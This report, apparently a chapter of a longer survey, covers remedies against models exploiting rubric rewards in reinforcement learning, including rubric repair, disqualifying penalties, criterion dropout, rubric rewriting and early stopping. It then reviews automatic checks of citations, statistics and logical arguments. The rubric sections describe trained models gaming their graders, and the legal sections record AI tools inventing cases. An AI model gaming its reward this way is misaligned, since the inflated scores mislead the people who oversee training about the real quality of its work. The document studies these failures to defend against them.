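Developers can make rubrics harder to exploit by repairing them before training, changing how they are scored, hiding or rewriting criteria during training, or stopping training earlier. Each remedy helps somewhat but leaves part of the problem, and most of the evidence comes from other AI graders. Human experts wrote many of the test criteria and checked some of the graders, but none of the teams reports asking experts whether the remedy made a trained model's arguments sounder.

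### Testing a rubric against bad answers

A language model that writes a rubric straight from a question can leave out important requirements. For example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France might require only that the answer name Paris, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia would get full marks.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, search for such gaps before training begins. Their method, RubricArmor, repeats four steps:

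1. An attacker model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and names the fault.
2. A grader checks that the answer gets full marks.
3. A judge model that can't see the rubric decides whether the fault is real and serious.
4. A repair model revises the criteria. The revision stands only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewing model finds the other valid criteria intact.

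The process ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. On average, the repaired rubrics scored the better answer higher in 77.1% of pairs, compared with 70.1% before repair and 74.0% for the best rival method. When the attacker only described possible faults without writing an answer, the figure was 71.7%, so most of the improvement depended on having a concrete bad answer to test.

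Some of the pairs contain one objectively correct answer and one incorrect answer, so the improvement is not just closer agreement with another AI grader. On a set of reasoning problems, accuracy rose from 53.7%, barely above guessing, to 67.1%. A rival method reached 68.1%.

Three small models trained with the repaired rubrics did better than those trained with rival rubrics on 13 of 15 measures. They also improved by 2.0 to 3.3 points out of 100 on medical questions with criteria written by doctors. An AI grader, GPT-4.1, produced all these scores. Yang and colleagues did not measure exploitation itself, and they describe their evidence that it fell as indirect.

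The attacker, judge and repair models are the same language model with different instructions. If that model doesn't detect that a memo on night buses needs a comparison with other cities, it probably won't attack the rubric on this point or count the omission as a fault.

Rubrics written by language models can remain easy to exploit. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, answers written to exploit such rubrics succeeded on at least 36% of 45 especially difficult tasks, whichever model wrote the rubrics. The answers never succeeded against rubrics that followed the known facts of each task. But the measured rate depends heavily on how researchers verify the exploits. For one model's rubrics, it ranged from 33.3% to 75.6%, even though the answers and scores stayed the same.

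### Penalties that extra points cannot offset

When a rubric reward is a weighted sum, an answer can make up for a false claim by earning points elsewhere. Some developers therefore treat serious faults as disqualifying. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes a reward that falls to −1 if a forecasting model invents a fact, even if the rest of its work is good. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which deals with questions about images, a confirmed fault cancels the credit for both the rubric and the final answer.

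Such a penalty can work even if the grader misses many faults. In the medical example where a rubric demanded studies that didn't exist, the answer with invented studies scored 0.69 and the honest one 0.14. Suppose an invented study now earns −1 if the grader catches it, which happens with probability *p*, and the grader never wrongly accuses the honest answer. The dishonest answer's average reward is then

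0.69(1 − p) − p

This is less than 0.14 if *p* is above about 0.33. So the penalty would favour honesty if the grader caught just over a third of the inventions. But training would also favour inventions that are harder to catch, which could push *p* back below a third. A grader that can't look up studies may catch very few to begin with.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a milder penalty. The researchers added a failure clause to each of their all-or-nothing groups of criteria. Each clause names a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points. An AI grader then scored their small model at 36.8 on criteria written by the doctors. This was slightly higher than with grouping alone but still far below the untrained model's 54.1.

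The new reward penalised some faults much more than others. Before training, adding a needless high-risk test to an answer lowered the reward by 5.8 points out of 100, but deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 2.2.

Training the model to imitate example answers, without reinforcement learning, raised its score on the doctors' criteria but lowered its score on medical exam questions from 65.2% to 59.5%.

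### Choosing a better grader

In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, a stronger grader greatly reduced exploitation, and a strong grader need not be very large. GPT-OSS-20B matched their reference panel on 90.4% of medical verdicts, close to the 92.1% for the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. Qwen3-30B-A3B matched the panel on only 61.9%, and in almost all of the mismatches it gave credit where the panel did not. Developers should therefore test graders before choosing one, preferably against expert verdicts on answers from the model they are training.

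Better grading can't make up for a criterion missing from the rubric. Even in the least damaging run, which used science questions and the strong grader, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original model when the judges had no rubric.

### Hiding criteria at random

A model can learn a trick, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary, if the same criterion rewards it at every training step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by ignoring a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step. They score all the answers to a question in that step on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable. Tests after training use the full rubric.

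Suppose one answer leads its group by 4 points because of a single criterion, and another leads by 4 because of four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 2 points. But the first lead is either 0 or 4, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second has a standard deviation of 1. Dropout therefore makes the reward noisier for answers that rely on one criterion. The researchers offer this only as an intuition for why dropout might work.

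To measure exploitation, the researchers tested the model every 20 steps on questions from outside the training data. Two graders scored the same answers: the training grader, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one from another developer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much. Without dropout, the stronger grader's score for medical answers peaked around step 240 and then fell, while the training grader's score kept rising. A fixed difference in harshness can't explain this, because the two scores would then rise and fall together. The result suggests exploitation, although the stronger grader could also have become less accurate as the answers changed.

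The table shows results for the largest model, with 8 billion parameters:

| | Medicine, no dropout | Medicine, 50% dropout | Science, no dropout | Science, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger grader's highest score during training | 31.2 | 31.5 | 67.5 | 69.8 |
| Stronger grader's average score, steps 400–600 | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Criteria credited only by the training grader, steps 400–600 | 40.4% | 37.2% | 37.3% | 29.5% |

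Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with 50% dropout and 21.5 points without. Stopping at the peak without dropout would have produced a much better model (67.5) than training to the end with dropout. Dropping 60% of the medical criteria gave a slightly worse average than dropping none, perhaps because too few criteria remained to cover what mattered.

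The medical gains may be due to chance. The researchers repeated only one of these settings, 50% dropout on medical questions with a 4-billion-parameter model. The average was 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other, compared with 23.2 in the single run without dropout. The science gains for the largest model are bigger, but each comes from a single run.

Some evidence suggests that dropout preserved more than surface features. At step 600, the largest science model met 55.9% of the criteria that required comparisons, versus 41.9% without dropout. The 4-billion-parameter model showed no such gain at the same dropout rate. No human experts checked the verdicts on whether criteria were met.

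Many rubrics also repeat a requirement in different words, so a model can still earn points for it when one version is dropped. If two criteria say the same thing, dropping each independently with a 50% chance removes both a quarter of the time, while dropping them as a unit removes both half the time. Block Dropout, which drops them as a unit, improved the average score by 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout, but the 2.8 comes from the medical setting, which was repeated, and the other pair of runs there favoured ordinary dropout by 1.1 points.

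### Rewriting the rubric during training

In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) add criteria to the rubric as the model changes. At each step, OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers, each with one from the current model and one from an earlier version. It lists differences that the human-written rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new weighted criteria.

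They also give a mathematical argument for adding criteria. If an answer's true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, the error in a training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric. If the missing criteria are worth 10 points, adding 4 points' worth of them would lower this limit by 40%. But the argument assumes the new criteria are correct and the grader applies them properly.

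New criteria can be wrong. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a rubric on testing for carbon dioxide that requires the answer to mention that limewater turns milky. They suggest that the rubric omits a useful point, that this reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion based on that point would reward a false claim.

On new science and maths questions, an AI grader gave the untrained model 33.6% of the points in human-written rubrics. Training with fixed human-written rubrics raised this to 39.2%, and adding criteria during training raised it to 41.5%. On GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions with known answers, the corresponding accuracies were 34.7%, 36.2% and 38.1%. These results are better evidence that the model became more accurate, but the last gain is only about four of the 198 questions. Choosing the right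 option also doesn't show that the model can argue for it.

People labelled answers to 500 prompts from each of the study's two datasets, and Rezaei and colleagues used these labels to choose a grader for training. They don't report asking people to judge the trained model's answers.

They instruct o3-mini to base every new criterion on something in one of the answers and not on its own knowledge. If none of the answers about night buses includes a comparison with other cities, this method won't add a criterion for one.

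Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) partly address this in *DR Tulu* by giving the rubric-writing model search results as well as answers. They trained a model to write research reports with citations, and added rewards and penalties during training. One penalty was for copying retrieved text word for word to get a better citation score. Their system discards new criteria on which all the answers score the same and keeps those that separate the answers most.

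Rewriting the rubrics improved the average benchmark score by up to 2 points over using only the initial ones. This is a small part of the gain from reinforcement learning, which raised the average from 53.9 to 65.6. Medical experts helped prepare a further test of 47 questions about genetic diseases. The finished model included more of the facts the experts had identified than the untrained model did with the same search tools. But Shao and colleagues don't report a comparison between fixed and changing rubrics on this test, so it doesn't show whether the rewriting helped.

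Giving more weight to criteria that some answers meet and others fail can also backfire. In Rubric Dropout, doing this with a fixed medical rubric led to an average score of 27.0, compared with 28.2 for ordinary training. Answers may differ on a criterion because only some of them exploit it.

Several methods from October 2026 develop these ideas:

- *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) describes training that switches to improving the rubric-writing model when answers' scores become too similar to guide learning.
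- The method in *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) rewrites penalties to catch subtler forms of the same fault, without changing how many points they cost.
- Fan and Yoon revise criteria using the model's mistakes and edited versions of its answers, while trying to preserve what the original criteria required.

Shan and Shao warn that when a model and its rubric change together, they can reinforce each other's mistakes, and the meaning of a criterion can drift. They suggest keeping a fixed set of answers and scoring them again during training. They would measure drift as 1 minus the correlation between the new scores and the original ones. Nobody has yet validated this measure, and it would miss a criterion that was wrong from the start.

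### Deciding when to stop

Since scores often peak before training ends, stopping at the peak could prevent much of the damage. Developers can look for the peak with a stronger grader, but frequent grading is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs no outside grader.

They first show the model the rubric and have it write ten answers to each of 300 test questions. They then calculate how likely the model finds those same answers with and without the rubric in view. The gap is the difference between the average log-probabilities per token:

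gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

If the model typically gives each token a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it, the gap is ln(0.40) − ln(0.50), or −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.47, the gap shrinks to −0.06. A gap near zero means the model has learned to answer almost as if it could see the rubric.

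In the four main training runs, the gap's correlation with the reference panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. Two measures can correlate highly just because both improve early in training, so the timing of their peaks is more informative. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, whereas the training grader's score peaked at or near the end. On medical questions with the weak grader, stopping when the gap was smallest would have left the panel's score at most 0.13 percentage points below its best, for models of three sizes. Stopping at the training grader's peak would have left it 0.45 to 1.81 points below.

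In both runs with the weak grader, the panel's scores stayed high for answers written with the rubric in view. The gap would be misleading if those answers had got worse during training. In medicine, the untrained model scored 0.75 when it could see the rubric, higher than the trained model ever scored without seeing it. Longer answers don't explain the pattern either, because answers grew most in the runs where the gap stopped shrinking.

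However, the gap measures only how well the model has learned the rubric, including any flaws in it. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training. A developer relying on it would have continued training, even though judges without the rubric usually preferred the original model's answers.

### Comparing answers without the rubric

Developers should also compare the trained model's answers with the original model's without using the rubric, because this can reveal faults that no criterion covers. AI graders are a weak choice for this comparison because they sometimes prefer the worse answer and can disagree completely about a whole subject.

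Experts would be better, but they need time to check claims. They should also see answers of similar length, because making weaker answers longer changed many attorneys' preferences. With 100 independent comparisons, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, which is probably small enough to detect a 60% preference but not a 53% one.

Developers should keep these verdicts out of the training reward, or the model could learn to exploit them too. They should also ask the experts to identify any flawed step in the argument, because a preference alone won't show where the flaw is.

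## Which parts of an argument can software check?

Experts who look for flaws in an argument also have to look up references and redo calculations, and software can do some of that work. In partial verification, programs check the parts they can and people judge the rest. A program can check whether a cited source exists, whether a quotation appears in it and whether some reported statistics are possible. Someone has to read the source to decide whether it supports a claim, and AI models still make many mistakes when they do this. The conclusion may not follow from the claims even if every claim passes these checks.

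### Does the source exist?

The simplest check compares a reference with a list of real ones. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), which classifies the errors of legal AI systems, gives the example of an answer that cites Article 1300 of China's Civil Code. The code has only 1,260 articles, so a program can reject the reference without interpreting any law.

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool that compares citations of American court decisions with more than 18 million in CourtListener, a database run by the non-profit Free Law Project. A program should also compare case names, because a citation can lead to a real but different case. In an example from *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), an AI-written document cites "995 F.2d 348" (page 348 of volume 995 in a series of law reports) for a decision about grand jury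 subpoenas, but the case on that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum*.

A failed search doesn't prove that a case was invented, because free databases of American decisions have gaps. Liu and colleagues tested AI agents on excerpts from briefs, the written arguments that lawyers submit to a court. The excerpts included 132 genuine citations that a search of CourtListener, one of these databases, did not find. An agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash reported 65.9% of them as errors. One using GPT-5 reported 25.0%, partly because it looked for the missing cases elsewhere. Canada has a free national database that is nearly complete for judgments since 2001, so a failed search there is stronger evidence that a case was invented.

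### Is the quotation in the source?

Once a program has the text of a source, it can search that text for the quotation. It has to ignore differences in spacing and allow for the brackets and ellipses that writers use to mark changes. If it allows too many differences, it may accept a quotation that leaves out the word "not".

Liu and colleagues altered quotations by replacing one or two words with synonyms, such as changing "falls within" to "resides within". The GPT-5 agent caught 95.2% of these changes. An exact text search should catch all of them if it has the complete opinion, but about a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

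A writer can also get past this check by deleting the quotation marks. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who did this after his opponents complained about invented quotations in an AI-edited brief. His corrected version kept the same false descriptions of the cases without the quotation marks, so a quotation checker would have had nothing to test.

Quotation checks can also help with grading. For each criterion in a rubric, an AI grader can quote a passage as evidence that the answer meets it, and a program can confirm that the passage is in the answer. But as Nagl points out, the quotation does not show that the passage meets the criterion.

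### Are the numbers possible?

Nick Brown and James Heathers (2017), in *The GRIM Test*, describe a check that needs only an average and the number of answers behind it. Suppose 28 people each answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, and a paper reports a mean of 3.47. The total of the answers must be a whole number, so the mean must be a whole number divided by 28:

- 97/28 = 3.464, which rounds to 3.46
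- 98/28 = 3.50

No whole-number total gives a mean of 3.47, so either the mean or the number of people must be wrong, though the test doesn't reveal which. The same reasoning exposes the error that so few readers noticed in the heart trial report, since 18.1% of 200 patients would be 36.2 people.

With 28 answers, the mean can have only 28 of the 100 possible two-decimal endings, so a random typing error in the decimals would pass the test about 28% of the time. With 100 answers or more, every two-decimal mean is possible and the test can't detect errors.

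The test can raise a false alarm only if the person running it makes a wrong assumption about the data. If each person's score was the average of four questions, there were 112 answers, and a mean of 3.47 is possible because 389/112 rounds to it. Anyone who runs the test therefore has to read the methods section first.

Brown and Heathers looked at 260 psychology articles and could apply the test to 71, of which 36 contained at least one impossible mean. They asked for the data behind 21 articles and received them for nine. All nine had at least one reporting error, and three needed extensive corrections. So none of the nine was a false alarm, but researchers who share their data may not be typical.

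The program statcheck looks for a different inconsistency, a p-value that doesn't match the numbers reported with it. A p-value is how often chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Papers normally print the test statistic and the degrees of freedom beside the p-value, so a program can recalculate it from those two numbers.

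For example, a paper might report "t(28) = 1.90, p = .03". Statcheck would use the 1.90 and the 28 to calculate a p-value of about 0.07, which is not significant. However, 0.03 would be correct for a one-sided test, which counts only extreme results in the predicted direction. If the authors used a one-sided test and the program doesn't detect this, it flags a correct p-value as an error.

Michèle Nuijten and colleagues ran the program statcheck on psychology papers published between 1985 and 2013. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology* (2016) reports that half of the papers with significance tests contained at least one p-value that didn't match its test statistic and degrees of freedom. In one in eight papers, an inconsistency might have changed whether a result was significant.

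In a 2017 follow-up study, researchers compared statcheck with checks by hand. The program found between 85.3% and 100% of the inconsistencies and wrongly flagged between 0% and 4% of the consistent results, depending on its settings and on how the researchers treated disputed cases. If 100 of 1,000 results were inconsistent, statcheck would, at the worst of these rates, find 85 of them and wrongly flag 36 consistent ones. It reads only results in psychology's standard format, so it misses most results in tables.

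Both tools test only whether published numbers are consistent with each other. Neither would have caught Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet error, because the paper did not print the figures that the formula left out.

### Does the source support the claim?

This step again requires judgment, because a reader has to decide what a passage means and how strong a claim it can support. Lawyers make this judgment whenever they cite a case, and several teams have tested whether AI models can make it for them.

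Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took citations from court opinions and lawyers' briefs and spoiled some of them. He replaced the cited case with another one or changed only the page number. Models then read the paragraph and the cited text, and decided whether the text supported the point. They caught 93–100% of the replacements by an unrelated case, but far fewer of the wrong pages. Results for four of the 14 models and settings were:

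| | Wrong pages caught, opinions | Valid citations flagged, opinions | Wrong pages caught, briefs | Valid citations flagged, briefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% | 79.6% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 82.0% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 82.7% | 11.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 54.0% | 5.4% |

When the models missed a wrong page, it was usually because the page was on the same topic. Telling them to check whether the cited page supported the claim helped them catch more of these errors, but also made them wrongly flag more valid citations.

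False alarms matter more when errors are rare. If 50 of 1,000 citations in court opinions gave the wrong page, GPT-5.4 would catch about 30 of them and wrongly flag about 124 valid ones. A clerk would have to read about 154 pages to find about 30 errors, which is still less work than reading all 1,000.

Some of the page numbers counted as missed errors may have been correct, since a judge can make the same point on several pages. Three legal analysts who checked a small sample agreed with Verma's labels 84–88% of the time. A wrong page number is also a less serious mistake than a misdescribed holding (the point of law that a court decided). The GPT-5 agent caught 83.2% of the holdings that Liu and colleagues altered, compared with 52.8% of the wrong page numbers.

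That agent found 84.4% of the errors Liu and colleagues had planted, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained one. An agent using Claude Opus 4.8 found fewer of the planted errors (62.8%), but 76.1% of the passages it flagged contained one. A few of the apparent false alarms were real mistakes. The agents found more than ten of these in the original briefs, which all dated from before 2022.

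A lawyer may also have a stack of cases, none of which supports the point. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested this situation by giving six language models 5,314 passages from court opinions and asking which of several holdings belonged with each citation, or whether none did. In 1,670 passages, Demir had replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case. The models chose a wrong holding in 38–86% of these passages instead of answering "none".

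Most of those models were small or cheap, and all of them reasoned as briefly as their settings allowed, so stronger ones might do better. Demir also tested models that give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of these chose a wrong holding in 30% of the altered passages, but answered "none" in 26% of the passages where the right holding was available. When the best language model's answers were accepted only if one of these models agreed, its wrong citations fell by half, but a person has to review the remaining answers.

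### Invented and misdescribed cases in court

Court filings are a harder test of citation checking because the errors are real and an opponent has a reason to look for them. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on false AI-generated material. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) put the number of cases at 712 in December 2025, and *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put it at 2,334 on 23 November 2026.

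The best-known entry in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023 for a submission written with ChatGPT. The submission is remembered for its invented cases, but the entry lists one false quotation and seven misdescriptions of case law as well as ten fabrications.

Demir cites a public tracker, apparently Charlotin's, in which 933 of 2,203 court matters (42%) involved a real authority that did not support the point. We can't tell from this figure how many filings would have passed a check that their authorities exist, because the same filing can also cite invented ones. Some indication comes from a run of 50 entries that Charlotin dates between 9 and 23 January 2026. Seventeen of them involve misdescribed material, but 16 of those 17 also involve something invented. Only three of the 50 involve nothing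 invented, and two of those three involve only false quotations.

One explanation is that AI tools rarely misdescribe a real case without also inventing one. Another is that courts read the other citations more carefully once they find an invented case. If the second is right, many filings that only misdescribe real cases are missing from the database.

New cases have become less frequent during 2026. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in about the first eight weeks of the fourth, up to 23 November, though some recent decisions may not have reached him yet. He attributes the decline largely to better AI tools, and he thinks there are not that many cases overall. The decline could also mean that more lawyers now check whether the cases they cite exist, which would leave less obvious errors in place.

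Legal research tools that search a database before answering can still hallucinate, because the model may misread the real cases that the search finds. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Varun Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested several commercial tools, including some that their sellers had advertised as free of hallucinations. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that didn't support it. The tools hallucinated on 17–33% of questions, a result that UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still cites.

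Those products have changed, and later tests measured different things. Liu and colleagues asked eight successive versions of ChatGPT to draft legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. Early versions invented or misnamed around 25% of the cases they cited. The rate fell to 1.23% in a version from 2024, but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Both newer rates are much lower than the earlier 17–33%, but they count errors per citation instead of per answer and leave out real cases cited for the wrong point.

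Hicks describes the legal AI company Harvey's 2026 test of AI-written briefs. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client could have contested, dropped good arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions a court had since set aside. A citator, a database that tracks what later courts did with a decision, can catch reliance on a decision that was set aside. Hicks recommends having a lawyer who knows the client and the case check for needless concessions.

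### Splitting a text into claims

A long answer can contain both true and false statements, so a single verdict on it is hard to interpret. Many systems therefore split the text into short claims and check them one at a time.

*LeMAJ* (Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check legal answers point by point. A language model divides an answer into "legal data points", each of which makes sense by itself. It compares them with the question and the legal document, and labels each one correct, incorrect or irrelevant. It also lists points that the answer should have included. Suppose a lease lets a tenant leave after giving 30 days' notice by letter, and an answer states that the tenant must give 30 days' notice and may do so by email. The model should label the notice period correct and the use of email incorrect. In the paper's tests, this method matched lawyers'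 assessments more closely than the other automatic methods did.

Checking a research report takes an extra step because each claim may have a different source. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to pair each cited statement in a report with the web address of its source. A program then retrieves the page, and a model decides whether it supports the statement. Liu and colleagues (2026) use agents to check legal briefs in a similar way. The agents list the citations, quotations and holdings in an excerpt and mark each as correct, hallucinated or pending while they search.

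All these systems use an AI grader for the final comparison, so they inherit its mistakes. They can also lose information when they split the text. Take the sentence "Assaults fell by 36 because the city added night buses." A model might divide it into two claims:

- The city added night buses.
- Assaults fell by 36.

Both claims are true, and city records would confirm them. The error was the causal link, "because", which neither claim includes. A more careful model would keep the causal statement as a third claim, but an answer with 11 supported claims and one false inference would still score 92%. The score gives equal weight to all 12 claims, even if the recommendation depends entirely on the false one.

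Inferences are also harder to look up than facts. Analysts write memos to reach conclusions that nobody has published yet, so a search for a source often fails even when the reasoning is good. Some researchers try to test the inference itself by translating the argument into formal logic, which claim checkers don't attempt.

### Running the checks on the night-bus memo

The memo credits added buses with the whole drop in assaults and cites a real but irrelevant study. The checks give these results:

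| Check | Material in the memo | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of the source | The published study | Pass |
| Quotation | None | Nothing to check |
| Arithmetic | 200 − 164 = 36; 36/200 = 18%; 36 × $50,000 = $1.8 million | Pass |
| GRIM and statcheck | No means of whole-number answers and no p-values | Nothing to check |
| Support from the source | The claim that night buses reduce assaults | Fail, if the grader reads the study properly |

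The last check is useful because an official might never open the study. But the analyst can satisfy it by citing a relevant study, such as a sound trial in which night buses reduced assaults in another city. The memo would then pass every check in the table and still claim 36 prevented assaults instead of about 2.

The checks miss this error because they test only what the analyst wrote, and the analyst left the 17% fall in comparable cities out of the memo.

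A strict claim checker might flag the claim that the buses prevented 36 assaults, because no source gives that number. It would also have to flag the corrected memo's figure of 2, which no source gives either. To prefer 2 over 36, a grader has to consider what would have happened without the buses.

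## Can prose arguments be checked by translating them into logic?

Some researchers test whether an argument's conclusion follows by having a language model translate each step into a logical formula. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of formulas can all be true together, then checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones. Solvers are very reliable, but they check only the formulas, which may not match what the author wrote. The method works best for rules with numbers and clear conditions, such as those in tax law. For other arguments, it is mainly useful for finding unstated premises.

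### How VeriCoT checks an argument

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, describe a system for checking the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. VeriCoT keeps a list of everything established so far and goes through the steps in order:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula. If it still can't do so after several attempts, VeriCoT marks the step as untranslatable.
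2. The solver checks whether the formula conflicts with the list. If it does, the step is contradictory.
3. The solver checks whether the formula follows from the list. If it does, the step is entailed and joins the list.
4. If the formula neither conflicts with the list nor follows from it, a language model proposes missing premises from the question, the source documents or common sense. If the step follows with their help, the premises and the step both join the list. Otherwise, the step is unsupported.

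The solver tests whether a step follows by searching for a situation where everything on the list is true and the step is false.

In Feng and colleagues' example, a model has to decide whether Charlie qualifies for a benefit in 2023. The source document grants the benefit to children under 21 who live with a parent. The model reasons as follows:

- **Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob.** VeriCoT takes this premise from the question.
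- **Charlie is at most 18 in 2023.** This follows only after VeriCoT adds a common-sense premise, that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth.
- **A child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies.** This follows from the document's broader rule for children under 21.
- **Charlie therefore qualifies.** This follows from the earlier steps.

The solver can reject a new premise that contradicts the list, but it can't check whether the premise is true. It would accept "the sky is purple" if nothing on the list ruled that out. VeriCoT can therefore use an AI grader to check whether a document supports the premises drawn from it and whether common-sense premises are acceptable in context. On questions about tax law, the grader approved 93.5% of the premises from documents and 83.9% of the common-sense ones.

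### What a pass means

Feng and colleagues ran VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, on 400 logic puzzles from a collection called ProofWriter, 340 biomedical questions, and 367 questions from SARA, a dataset on US tax law. The last row of the table follows from the other three:

| | Logic puzzles | Biomedicine | Tax law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that passed every check | 45.2% | 25.3% | 15.2% |
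| Correct answers, all reasoning | 75.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% |
| Correct answers, reasoning that passed | 94.1% | 84.3% | 87.0% |
| Correct answers, reasoning that failed | about 61% | about 80% | about 79% |

On the puzzles, passing the check was good evidence that the answer was right. In tax law, only about 56 pieces of reasoning passed, and about 49 of them had correct answers. We would expect about 45 if passing had nothing to do with correctness, so the difference could be due to chance. Failing the check in tax law was also poor evidence that an answer was wrong, because most of the reasoning that failed had correct answers.

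Correct answers are an imperfect measure of translation quality. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* that a solver can reach the right verdict even when the formulas are wrong.

Most passes seem to have depended on premises that VeriCoT added. Without that step, only 0.6% of the tax reasoning passed.

Feng and colleagues give an example of each kind of failure. In a biomedical answer, the model wrote that certain channels in cell membranes let large drug molecules through, which contradicted an earlier step that only small molecules could pass. In a puzzle about animals, the model wrote that the mouse eating the tiger was the only case of one animal eating another. VeriCoT marked this claim as unsupported. It was false, because the rabbit also ate the dog, a fact given in the puzzle but missing from VeriCoT's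 list.

The untranslatable step came from an answer about tax, which said that "there might be jurisdictional implications". VeriCoT's formulas could not express possibility. When given feedback about the problem, the model deleted the sentence, and its reasoning passed the check. The caveat was unnecessary in this case, but rewarding a model for passing could teach it to leave out useful caveats too.

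The researchers also trained a small model to prefer reasoning that passed. This final stage of training raised the model's pass rate by about 4 percentage points on both the puzzles and the biomedical questions, but changed its accuracy by less than one point.

### Translating the night-bus memo

To translate the memo's claim that the buses prevented 36 assaults, let N be the number of assaults that would have happened without the added buses:

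- Assaults before the change: 200
- Assaults after the change: 164
- Conclusion: N − 164 = 36

The solver looks for a value of N that makes the conclusion false while the two figures stay the same. One such value is 166, which would mean the buses prevented only 2 assaults, so the conclusion does not follow.

The conclusion does follow if we add the premise that nothing else changed the number of assaults, because N is then 200 and 200 − 164 = 36. VeriCoT could add this premise to its list, where an official would see that the memo's argument depends on it.

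The solver can't determine whether the premise is true. Suppose someone adds a second premise, that assaults would have fallen by 17% anyway, as they did in comparable cities. N would then be 166. The solver would report that N can't be both 200 and 166, but it couldn't determine which premise to reject. If nobody adds the second premise, an AI grader has to decide whether "nothing else changed the number of assaults" is acceptable. The grader may be more likely to object now that the assumption is explicit.

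A careless translation could also hide the premise. A model might define the number of assaults prevented as the number before minus the number after. The conclusion would then follow by subtraction, so VeriCoT would add nothing to its list and the memo would pass with the same error.

### How often translations go wrong

A solver does not guarantee that the formulas represent the text accurately, as *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) points out. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem on clauses from real confidentiality agreements. A model had to decide whether a clause entailed a statement, contradicted it or did neither.

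An existing dataset had labelled pairs of contract clauses and statements by ordinary legal interpretation. Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 of these pairs by strict logic, and 71 changed from entailed to open. In one pair, the clause allowed the recipient to use information only for the purpose for which the other party had disclosed it, and the statement was that the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement. A lawyer might accept this inference, but it assumes that the agreement states the purpose. Even under the strict definition, two annotators agreed on only 81% of labels. Most of their disagreements were about whether a statement needed an extra assumption.

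The researchers then tested five models on 610 pairs, including some they had written to supply the missing assumptions. Each model judged the text directly, translated it and reasoned about the formulas itself, or translated it for a solver. The last two columns show how often each method wrongly marked an open statement as entailed, as a share of all pairs:

| | Correct, text only | Correct, model with formulas | Correct, solver | Wrongly entailed, text only | Wrongly entailed, solver |
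|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 20.3% | 3.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 17.4% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 12.1% | 1.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 25.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 30.4% | 11.3% |

The solver approved fewer unsupported statements than any model did when reading the text. But it also missed more statements that the clause entailed, and overall accuracy fell for every model except Claude. Broken programs were part of the reason. After three rounds of repair, between 6% and 29% of the programs from the other four models were still unusable, compared with none of Claude's.

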